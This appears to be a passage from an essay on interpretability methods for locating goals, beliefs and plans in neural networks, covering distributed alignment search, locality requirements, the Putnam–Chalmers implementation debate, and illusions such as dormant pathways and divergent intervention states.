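Zaghw and colleagues also tested the idea on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each input was a list of ten numbers made by adding contributions from two pairs of hidden factors. The autoencoders compressed it into two blocks of two coordinates and reconstructed it with an additive map. They trained a reference network and ten others, but kept only the four of those ten that reconstructed their inputs well enough. They then changed a factor by editing its block in the reference network, translated the edit into the four networks' coordinates one block at a time, and compared the outputs with the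 correct ones. The error never exceeded 1.2 per cent of the variance in the data. Independently trained networks can therefore share blocks without sharing the coordinates inside them, at least when their design matches the way the data were made, as it did here.

Each block in this experiment also held a second factor that the causal model ignored, so many states of the block stood for the same value of the variable. The researchers chose the state closest to the block's current one. Anyone who wanted to set an agent's goal would also have to choose a state, because "go right" may correspond to many states of the goal's block, and the causal model gives no reason to prefer one.

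The theorem takes the blocks as given and gives no method for finding them. It covers only exact matches in networks without randomness.

### Searching for separate subspaces

Researchers usually look for disjoint subspaces with distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced because earlier methods could find a variable only if it had its own units. In their version, the trained map is a rotation. To look for g and b in a layer of the steering network, one would assign the first few rotated coordinates to g and the next few to b, leave the rest unassigned, and train the rotation on swaps while keeping the network's weights fixed.

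Rotations (and reflections, which the search also allows) don't stretch the activations, so the new axes are always perpendicular. Each coordinate is also assigned to only one variable, so the subspaces for g and b can't overlap at any stage of the search, in any network. Finding separate subspaces is therefore no evidence that the network keeps the variables apart. The evidence comes from the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how well the network fits a description that assumes the variables are separate.

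This makes distributed alignment search stricter than linear disjointness requires. In the example with directions 60 degrees apart, g and b have separate subspaces, but a rotation of those two units can't give each variable a coordinate that is free of the other. A network that keeps the variables separate may therefore score poorly because their directions are not perpendicular. Geiger and colleagues note that non-linear functions could replace the rotation if they were invertible and differentiable, but they would be harder to run efficiently.

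The number of coordinates given to each variable also affects the result. In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues looked for the results of the two comparisons in a 16-unit layer of a network trained on the pairs task. The best IIA was 88 per cent with one coordinate per comparison, 97 per cent with two and 100 per cent with eight. The best match using separate groups of units in that layer was only 73 per cent. A researcher who tried only one coordinate might have concluded that the algorithm was roughly right but not exactly. With eight coordinates each, the two variables matched perfectly but filled the whole layer, leaving no room for anything else.

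### Learning the size of a block

Trying every size soon becomes impractical. A layer with 1,024 dimensions would need 1,024 separate searches, and a researcher who tried only a few sizes might miss the right one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues solved this in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns the sizes along with the rotation.

The method arranges the rotated coordinates in a row and gives each variable a block of the row with movable ends. At first the ends are blurred, so in a swap, a coordinate near the edge of a block takes part of its value from the source and part from the base. A setting called the temperature controls the blur. When it is 2, a coordinate two places inside one end, and far from the other, takes about 73 per cent of its value from the source. When it is 0.2, the share is over 99.9 per cent. The blur lets gradient descent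 move the ends gradually, which it could not do if each coordinate had to be wholly in or out. The temperature falls during training, but the blocks are strictly disjoint only in the final test, when each coordinate counts as fully inside a block or fully outside it.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whose task was to determine whether an amount of money lay between two prices. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. A causal model with one variable for "above the lower price" and another for "below the upper price" reached an IIA of 86 per cent. Two other causal models, one based on the midpoint of the range and one that treated the range as a single variable, reached 70 and 72 per cent. In a sample of searches across their experiments, each variable located needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions (roughly 200 to 400 out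 of 4,096). In the unsuccessful searches, the block of dimensions shrank to zero.

The method did not fully determine the sizes, because Wu and colleagues simplified by giving all the variables in a causal model the same width. That may suit two price comparisons, but it would be odd for an agent whose goal is a single destination and whose beliefs amount to a map of a city.

A rotation also has more freedom in a large layer, with more than 8 million adjustable angles in 4,096 dimensions compared with 120 in 16. Geiger and colleagues found that distributed alignment search could raise the IIA of an untrained network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input. In a similar check on an untrained language model of Alpaca's size, Wu and colleagues found a highest IIA of 69 per cent, barely above the 66 per cent achieved by always giving the most common answer. It fell to zero when they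 changed the instructions or the inputs. For Alpaca itself, the IIA stayed close to the model's accuracy under the same kinds of change. This is good evidence that the mapping had found something in the trained network, and I trust it more than the original score.

Even a block of the right size may not hold the variable it is labelled with. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a block that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100 per cent. They then searched inside the block with a second rotation and found that it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The block held the two words, and the network had not yet computed their relation. The same check on the pairs network found no such split, so that network had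 computed whether the items matched.

In the steering agent, a block that held the goal g and the belief b side by side would pass every swap test for the plan, because copying both always reproduces the source's action. To find out whether the network had already made the plan, a researcher would have to search inside that block for a smaller one whose swap changed the goal but not the belief.

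## What locality requires

Disjointness limits what two blocks may share, but not where either block may be. A researcher can therefore choose locations that make a network appear to have a goal and a belief when it has neither.

Suppose the steering network is only a lookup table. It has four hidden units, one for each combination of instruction and test result, and exactly one of them switches on in each run:

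- unit 1 for left and normal;
- unit 2 for left and reversed;
- unit 3 for right and normal;
- unit 4 for right and reversed.

The wheel turns right if unit 2 or unit 3 is on. We can assign the goal g to the input unit that carries the instruction, the belief b to the input unit that carries the test result, and the plan p to the output unit. These blocks share no units, and every swap gives the predicted action, because replacing one run's instruction with another's produces an ordinary input that the network handles correctly. Any network that performs the task would pass in the same way.

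Locality requires each variable's block to be a recognisable part of the network as built, of a kind the researcher names before searching. If blocks must consist of whole hidden units, the lookup table fails. To identify the goal, a block must include units 1 and 2 or units 3 and 4. To identify the belief, it must include units 1 and 3 or units 2 and 4. Every choice of goal block shares a unit with every choice of belief block, so the two cannot be separate.

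Locality also rules out blocks made of scattered units that have nothing in common except that together they give a good score. Without it, a goal's block could consist of one unit in layer 3, another in layer 9 and thirty more from elsewhere.

### Places in a network

The smallest part of a network that can hold a goal or belief is a single unit. One unit is enough for the driver's goal or belief, since each has two values. But if an agent's beliefs amount to a map of a city, a single unit would have to encode the whole map in one number, and the next layer would have to decode it.

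Networks that process images or game boards often have ready-made parts larger than a single unit, called channels. A channel is a sheet of units, one for each location on the board, which all apply the same weights to their own surroundings. One channel might mark the walls (a belief), another the square to reach (a goal) and another the squares the agent is going to cross (a plan). The shared weights determine which units belong to a channel, so the researcher can't choose its boundary.

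A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate vector of activations for each token at every layer. If the prompt gives the driver's instruction first and the result of the test turn afterwards, g and b start at different token positions. This separation is very weak evidence of locality, because in most language models the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The instruction's position therefore cannot carry the belief at any layer, whatever the model has learned. The plan has to form at a later position, where information about both has arrived, so researchers should check whether g and b are still separate there.

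Attention heads move information between positions, reading from some and writing to another. Assigning the goal to a head means that the head carries the goal, but not the belief, to the place where the plan forms. Another head may also carry the goal, in which case replacing the output of only one may have no effect.

### The order of goal, belief and plan

A plan depends on a goal and a belief, so it has to appear after them. To see how this affects a search, suppose a steering network works in three layers. The first holds g and b. The second holds q and r from the earlier algorithm, where q is 1 when both g and b are 1, and r is 1 when at least one of them is. The third combines q and r into the plan p. The second and third layers also contain a copy of g that nothing uses.

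| Layer | Units | Effect on the action of setting the goal there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g, b | the action changes as predicted |
| 2 | q, r, copy of g | none |
| 3 | p, copy of g | none |

Anyone can read the goal from the copy in layer 3 with perfect accuracy. But swapping that copy has no effect, so it gets only eight of the sixteen pairings right, as any block with no influence would. Such unused copies are likely in networks where each layer adds its results to a running total, because old information stays in the total until something removes it.

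A network may also compute the goal twice. Suppose the first layer has two goal units, one feeding q and the other feeding r. Swapping only the first gives the right action when the base agent believes its steering is reversed, but has no effect when it believes its steering is normal. Swapping only the second does the opposite. Swapping either unit alone gives the right action in twelve of the sixteen pairings, and swapping both gives it in all sixteen. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 75 per cent can therefore mean that a researcher has found only one of the two units. If the network computed the second copy in a later layer, a search confined to one layer would never find both.

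"One layer per component" is a poor version of locality. Suppose we require the goal g to be only in layer 1, the belief b only in layer 2 and the planner p only in layer 3. If each layer receives input only from the layer before, layer 2 must pass the goal on to the planner, so it holds the goal as well as the belief, which the requirement forbids. Connections that skip layers remove this contradiction, but the requirement would still rule out a driver that keeps g and b in separate units of the same layer.

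"One place at each step" is a weaker requirement. Variables present in the same layer at the same moment must occupy separate blocks of that layer, but the goal may move as the computation proceeds, and the plan may later occupy a unit that the goal used earlier.

The same problem arises over time if the driver plans two turns at once and then carries them out. If a researcher changes g after the first turn, the driver still makes the second as planned, although a causal model in which the goal determines every action predicts a change. The driver may still have a goal, but the causal model needs a separate goal variable for each time the driver plans, and the researcher has to set the right one before the planning happens.

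### Knowledge held in weights

The driver has to turn the wheel the opposite way when its steering is reversed. This rule lies in the weights that connect g and b to q and r, not in any unit.

In the causal model, the rule is part of the formula for p, not a variable, so no subspace of the activations corresponds to it. Interchange interventions cannot find the rule because it is in the weights, which are the same in every run, so the source run has no different value to copy.

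Testing for it would require editing the weights. In this network, q switches on when g + b reaches 2, and r when it reaches 1. If we set the two weights from b to zero, q never switches on and r equals g, so the driver ignores the state of its steering. We could say either that the driver no longer knows that reversal matters, or that it now always takes its steering to be normal. The same two weights carry both the belief's influence and the knowledge of what the belief implies, so this edit cannot separate them.

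An agent may hold its whole model of how its surroundings respond to its actions this way, as a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban seems to do. It can also hold goals this way. A driver trained always to go right only needs to turn the wheel right when b is 0 and left when b is 1, so it has no g to swap. The maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined could be similar, with activations that represent where the door is and weights that make it head for doors. This is awkward because they worry most about goals acquired in training.

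A researcher who requires separate subspaces for the goal, the world model and the planner would reject all these agents. To avoid this, the researcher could either count groups of weights as locations and test them by editing, or require locality only for the parts of a goal or world model that change from one input to the next.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers encountered the problem of gerrymandered places when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. One answer is that an object runs a program if we can map its physical states onto the program's states so that its physical changes match the program's steps. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes this simple mapping account as attractive but widely rejected.

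Putnam's 1988 argument shows the problem with counting any mapping from physical states to computational states as an implementation. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside ensure that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can therefore treat each of the seven minutes as a distinct state, label the first, third, fifth and seventh "A", and label the others "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. The same method works for any machine without inputs.

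In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. But no such definition would answer his deeper objection that a physical state counts as a computational state only relative to an observer who gives it that role.

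### Chalmers's separate regions

Chalmers's first reply was that the rock follows the right sequence only by accident. A real implementation must also make the right transitions under slightly different conditions, and from states it never actually enters.

He then found a way round his own reply. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that runs reliably through a series of states, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. If we label the combinations of clock and dial states suitably, the object implements every machine without inputs, including the steps that never occur. Most physical objects probably contain both parts.

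Even when machines have inputs, an object with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every machine that has its input-output behaviour. This is because each history leaves the object in a different state, and we can label these states as we like. Chalmers's example is a device that always outputs zero. If we add a dial and a record of inputs, it also implements a machine that works out whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Sutter and colleagues assume that no layer of a network loses information about its input. Like the record, this assumption ensures that different inputs lead to different states.

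Chalmers therefore moved to combinatorial state automata, machines whose states have parts. The state is a list of components, each with its own possible values and its own rule for changing. To implement such a machine, a physical system must have a distinct region for each component, and every combination of values must lead to the right changes. An arbitrary rock cannot meet these conditions for a complicated machine, because its regions do not affect one another in the required ways.

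If the regions did not have to be distinct, the extra structure would add nothing, because "goal" and "belief" could both refer to features of one undivided state. This happened when we numbered the steering network's four runs and read both variables from the number.

Chalmers admitted that the locality requirement still allows one kind of false implementation. Suppose a system has three regions, and at every step each region records the full contents of all three, plus the latest input. Each region then contains enough information for us to read any component from it. But the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times longer than at the start. No realistic system could do this, so Chalmers thought the problem was tolerable, although he wanted a further condition, perhaps that a single uniform mechanism produce each kind of change.

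This defence works well for a brain, which goes through a great many steps. It helps much less with a causal model that has a goal, a belief and a plan, because the planning may take only one step and the records need only triple once. A network's output gives it better protection, because after a swap the wheel turns either left or right, and nobody can relabel that result.

### Objections to the regions

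Chalmers wrote the longer statement of his view, *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, in 1993, but it was not published until 2012, when it appeared almost unchanged with commentaries and a reply. He was still largely sympathetic to it then.

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argued that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient. They are not necessary because radio signals at different frequencies can carry different components through the same space. Early computers also stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, where only their timing kept them apart. In a neural network, two directions in the same units are like two frequencies, and a unit that holds the goal in one step and the plan in the next is like the tube. Chalmers had raised a similar case, in which a computer with virtual memory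 moves data around and uses a pointer to keep track of it, so a component has no fixed region. He suggested that a more flexible kind of independence might be enough.

To show that regions are not sufficient, Sprevak divides an object into neighbouring regions. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any machine we like. If we treat whatever happens at the borders as signals between these machines, the whole object implements any combinatorial automaton. Sprevak thinks it would not be hard to extend this to steps that never occur. I doubt it, because each region would then have to respond correctly to every state its neighbours might be in, which is the demand that made Chalmers's records grow. The construction also requires that we be free to label the signals at the borders, but in a neural network the weights already determine what one unit passes to another.

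Sprevak nonetheless calls the independence of components the most important element of Chalmers's account. He complains that nobody has said what independence is. He would define it partly by what the components represent. That definition is hard to use here because researchers are still trying to establish what each block represents.

Other critics questioned how much we can learn from the components. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argued that finite combinatorial automata without inputs still have trivial implementations, and that such automata can perform any computation in a single step. So an agent's step from g and b to p could be a lookup table, even if each of the three variables had its own place. Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, proposed a new definition of implementation and found that it could not distinguish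 certain systems that match each other step for step but differ in structure. We may therefore learn little from a successful match about how complicated a system's causal structure is.

Shagrir argued that existing theories allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and compares it to a computer running two programs. Requiring locality may therefore still allow two goals in one network, and both mappings could be right.

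Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* sets out an objection from Peter Godfrey-Smith that uses a bucket of water as a drinks machine. A drink costs 15 cents, and the machine takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins. Each coin dropped into the bucket produces a unique pattern of ripples. We then build a device that detects the ripples and, for each pattern, releases nothing, a drink, or a drink and 5 cents change. The bucket now has the right behaviour and, under a suitable labelling, the right internal states. But the device does all the useful computation, much as the alignment map did the planning in Sutter and colleagues' proof that a goal can be found in any steering network.

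Schiller answers that two physical states count as the same computational state only if we can exchange them without disturbing what the system does next. We could exchange two states in which a drinks machine holds 10 cents, but after an exchange in the bucket we would have to rebuild the detector. The equivalent test for the driver is to copy g's block between two runs with the same goal and check that the action stays the same. This would detect a block that also carries the belief, if the belief affects the action through it. A block that does nothing would pass, so the test can only supplement swaps between runs with different goals. The test also fails if the alignment map is unrestricted, because the map's maker has already chosen an outcome for every such exchange.

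### What makes a place natural

Chalmers did not want to rest his reply to Putnam on a distinction between natural and unnatural states, because he saw no objective way to draw it. Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, tried to avoid the difficulty by starting from physical theories and working towards systems that people could build and use. Neural network researchers have an easier task than someone studying a rock, because they have a complete list of the network's parts and the operations that connect them.

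Those operations make some boundaries more natural than others. If the next layer only multiplies a layer's activations by weights and adds them up, we could rotate the activations and adjust the weights on either side to compensate, without changing what the network computes. The individual units in that layer are then no more natural than any other set of axes, so a goal that lies along a direction is as local as one that lies in a single unit. But if each unit passes its value through its own non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, the rotation would generally change the result, and the units are natural places because the computation treats each one separately.

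This still leaves some choice, which a researcher should make before seeing any scores. A language model with 40 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens has 800 combinations of layer and position. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten units from a single layer of 1,000. An IIA of 90 per cent is much stronger evidence if it is the best of 800 candidates than if it is the best of 10^23.

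## What passes the test without separate functions

A researcher can choose the layer in advance, allow only linear recoding, assign the goal and the belief to separate subspaces, and still be wrong about what those subspaces do. Changing the supposed goal may also change the network's beliefs, or it may change the action through a pathway that the network never uses without the intervention.

### Effects that add up and still spread

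Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether parts of a network that do not interact also have separate effects. They wrote a grammar that generated about 382,000 English sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used sparse autoencoders to look for these four concepts in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, with only a few active at a time, and then converts the list back into activations.

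By the usual measures, the features looked well separated. Most tracked only one concept, though fully capturing a concept generally took about ten features. Mueller and colleagues picked the feature that correlated best with each value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest level on the training sentences. They used classifiers on the model's final layer to measure how far this moved the log-odds of every value (the logarithm of the odds that the value is present).

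If D(i, j) is the size of the change in value j after steering the feature for value i, the two scores are:

- selectivity of the feature for i = D(i, i) ÷ the sum of D(i, j) over all unrelated values j;
- independence of value i = D(i, i) ÷ the sum of D(j, i) over all unrelated values j.

Other values of the same concept do not count as unrelated, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. A selectivity of 1 means a feature moved its own target as far as it moved all the unrelated values combined.

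| Model | Autoencoder | Mean independence | Mean selectivity | Best selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-70M | Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Pythia-70M | SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Top-K | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SSAE | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

These figures come from three autoencoder designs, trained on data in which the concepts were almost uncorrelated. The scores are somewhat harsh because they sum over many values. Positive sentiment has eight unrelated values, so a selectivity of 0.29 would mean that they moved, on average, about 0.43 times as far as the target. That is still a large side effect for someone who wants to change only the sentiment.

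Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and found that the result matched the sum of their separate effects almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case. The researchers call this property disjointness, but "additive effects" is a clearer name because the test measures the features' effects on the output, not which parts of the network they occupy.

Effects can add up without being separate. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for sentiment, y1, and another for tense, y2. The later layers compute a sentiment score of y1 + 0.5 × y2 and a tense score of 0.8 × y1 + y2. Raising y1 by 1 raises the sentiment score by 1, but it also raises the tense score by 0.8. Raising both coordinates by 1 raises the sentiment score by 1.5, which is the sum of the effects of raising each one alone. Any network that is linear from this layer onwards would pass the test, however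 thoroughly it mixed the two concepts.

A real planner can also fail the test. If a driver wants to go left and believes its steering is normal, changing either the goal or the belief makes it turn the wheel right, but changing both makes it turn the wheel left again. The effects of the two changes on the action are not additive, because the planner combines the goal and the belief to choose the action.

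Some of the spread in the experiment may come from the method. Five times the highest natural level is a strong intervention, and a feature that detects a concept in the input does not necessarily control it in the output. Still, a researcher who had stopped at the correlations, or at the additive effects, would have wrongly expected clean control.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

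A swap can also have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2 × h2 + h3, so x reaches the output only through h3. They call h1 disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. They call h2 dormant because it stays at 0 on ordinary inputs, though changing it would change the output.

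If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, the source is 4 higher on h1 and the same on h2. Swapping along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally spreads this difference over both units, raising each by 2, so the hidden state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The difference in the disconnected unit, h1, has activated the dormant unit, h2. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had copied the source's input, although h3 has not changed.

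Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the name-completion task used in the Pythia experiments. They trained two directions, each to carry the order of the two names. One was in an MLP layer, a set of units that transforms the activations at one token position, and the other was in the running total to which every layer adds its results. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent meant that the average preference had reversed.

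| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

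MLP layers have plenty of room for disconnected directions. The 3,072 units in this layer feed into only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions affect nothing later. By contrast, the direction in the running total hardly depended on a disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful account of what the model does.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. In the three-unit network, even h3 has such a part, because shifting the units by (0, −0.4, 0.8) doesn't change the output. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects h3, the one direction that everyone considers genuine.

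That calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but the swap then gives the full 5 for the genuine direction. It also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because this output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. So the test cannot pick out the genuine direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling. The test has more dimensions to use in GPT-2, where the next weights read 768.

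Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2 per cent of answers a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in preference can reflect a trivial change, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50 per cent. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the same signal, so three parts with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

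The two groups largely agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped about 70 per cent of answers by intervening on the running total and 4 per cent by intervening on the MLP layer. The groups disagree about whether a dormant pathway is an illusion or a discovery about what the network could do. A direction that works may be enough for someone who only wants to control an agent, but the −8 per cent matters more to someone who wants to know where the agent keeps its goal. Swapping the whole layer transfers everything the layer holds and still does not produce the effect.

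Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotation of the toy network's hidden layer would make the illusory direction the genuine one. Calling the direction illusory therefore depends on treating the three units as natural parts. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP units with the running total, which are built as separate parts of the network. Locality therefore gives a reason to reject that rotation that disjointness alone does not.

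### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turned the comparison with the whole state into a general check. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

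Suppose changing the input moves a state by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. Swapping along the 22.5-degree direction, halfway between the directions of (1, 0) and (1, 1), changes it by 1.207, and the perpendicular direction accounts for the remaining −0.207. If the output is only the second coordinate, swapping the whole state doesn't change it, but swapping along the 45-degree direction still changes it by 0.5.

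The usual training objective for distributed alignment search rewards larger effects, so the search tends to find such directions. In six small language models, swapping the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one movie review, swapping the whole state at a verb moved the model's answer 9 per cent as far as replacing the entire input did, while swapping the learned direction moved it 86 per cent as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess effect disappeared, which is strong evidence that the objective had caused it.

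This check is fair for a goal only when the two runs have different goals and the same belief. If two drivers differ in both goal and belief but turn the wheel the same way, swapping the whole state changes nothing, but swapping only g correctly reverses the turn, so the part should have a larger effect than the whole.

It also misses some illusions. In the three-unit network, the false direction and the whole state both change the output from 1 to 5, so the illusion can't be detected by comparing the sizes of their effects.

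### States the network never reaches by itself

Swaps can create unnatural states, and dormant pathways are one way these states can mislead a researcher. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues give a geometric reason why such states are common. Suppose the natural states of a layer fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce a state outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes, which already contains every combination of coordinates.

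An intervention that creates unnatural states is harmless to many claims if the later layers ignore the difference. For example, if those layers read a belief only from a number's sign, an unusual size does not matter. The problem is more serious if the new state activates something that is normally off. Grant and colleagues built a small network that gives a positive score to class A and zero to class B. They then added the average difference between the classes to B's states, a common way of turning one class into another. Both of B's states got a positive score, as intended. But one of them got it entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class, so the intervention's success did not show how the network normally recognises A.

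Such a change can also stay hidden until the context changes. An extended version of the network normally chooses a third class, C, only when a context value exceeds 1. After the intervention, it chooses C once the value exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the change.

On an artificial task with ten classes, training the map to keep swapped states close to natural ones reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed above 99 per cent. The new maps also worked better on classes outside their training set, and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on those classes. However, a swap that activates a hidden pathway can still look normal, because a swap along a learned direction never moves the state further than the distance between the two natural states.

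Swaps in agents unavoidably create some new states. If a driving network encountered reversed steering in training only when its instruction was "left", a swap that gives it the goal "right" and the belief "reversed" will create a combination it has never had. The researcher may want to know about exactly that case. Where possible, the researcher should also give the network an ordinary input with that combination and check that it acts the same way as it did after the swap.

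### Many mappings for one small network

Even when the swaps use only the network's own units, several mappings may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports 45,702 accounts of one XOR network. Of these, 159 were mappings found in a search for just two algorithms. All of them reached an IIA of 100 per cent, and both algorithms fitted. The measure already requires different variables to have separate sets of units, so this requirement did not narrow the choice to one. The other 45,543 accounts came from 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR alone. There were on average 535.8 ways per sub-network to interpret the units as logic gates.

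This network had only two hidden layers of three units. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of units per layer from two to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of their networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

The counts include the same algorithm in different units as separate accounts. That difference matters to someone who plans to edit a variable, though it may not matter to someone who asks only whether the network computes it. Preferring the simplest account does not always identify a single account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can favor one over the other.

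These are toy networks with more units than they need. Fewer accounts fit networks trained to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates, perhaps because those networks had less spare capacity. An agent that needs its units for many tasks might also allow fewer rival mappings, but checking this would require listing every mapping in a large network, which nobody can do.

### What further checks exclude

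The easiest extra check is to run the same search on a network with random weights. This catches maps that do the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues, for instance, found that their non-linear maps succeeded on untrained networks. But a mapping can fail on a random network and still be wrong about the trained one. For example, the dormant unit in the three-unit network has an effect only because of that network's particular weights, and random weights would not reproduce that effect.

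Control tasks come from an older debate about probes, which are classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore also trained each probe on labels they had assigned to words at random. A probe can learn these only by memorising them, so a large gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones suggests it is reading something from the network. When identifying parts of speech, linear probes had a larger gap than more flexible probes with similar accuracy on the real labels.

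But the gap depends on the activations as well as the probe, because memorising is evidently easier with some activations than with others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the activations came from a random model.

The choice of control also determines which other explanations a probe result can rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which of a model's internal states will lead to success. A state's position in the text might have been enough to predict this, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes still did better than their shuffled controls. A test for goals could similarly shuffle the goal labels only among runs with the same action. A probe that reads only the plan would then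 do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

Limiting the complexity of the map excludes recipes that choose the result of each swap separately. It does not guard against dormant pathways, because a single direction is already about as simple as a map can be. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends separate parts for each variable, tests for influences that the causal model leaves out, and interventions on several variables at once. For instance, setting g and b together would expose blocks that work one at a time but overwrite each other. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem of contrived maps but do not eliminate it.

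Testing on unseen inputs rules out mappings that have only memorised their training examples. Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues on this point for training each direction on a single pair of facts in a second experiment, which was on factual recall. A direction trained that way may only make the model return the source input's answer, which would match a causal model with no interesting variables.

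The result can depend on how much the new inputs differ from the original ones. On one set of new test prompts, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the learned direction still had a larger effect than the whole state in 223 of the 224 cases where a larger effect was possible. This advantage often disappeared when the test sentences were constructed differently. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives a stronger reason to test inputs that break familiar patterns. If two properties of an image always go together, more images of the same kind won't show which one a network uses. The paper proves that, for some network consistent with the observations, an account based only on those observations will mispredict at least 36 per cent of interventions in its test setting.

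### A goal block that holds the whole policy

One false mapping can pass all these checks because the block labelled "goal" depends only on the goal. Suppose the driver's goal block contains one instruction for normal steering and one for reversed steering. The block contains "left, right" if the driver wants to go left, and "right, left" if the driver wants to go right. A separate belief block selects which instruction to follow.

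Every swap gives the predicted action. Copying the goal block brings over the source's two instructions, and the base's belief determines the correct one. Copying the belief block works equally well. Nothing is dormant and no state is unnatural, but the goal block holds a complete policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation, and the later layers only look up the answer.

Searching inside the block can reveal that it holds separate instructions rather than only a destination. If we copy only the second instruction from a driver that wants to go right into one that wants to go left, the block becomes "left, left". The driver then turns the wheel left whatever it believes about the steering, so it goes left with normal steering and right with reversed steering, which matches neither destination. A block that held only a destination would have no separate instructions to swap.

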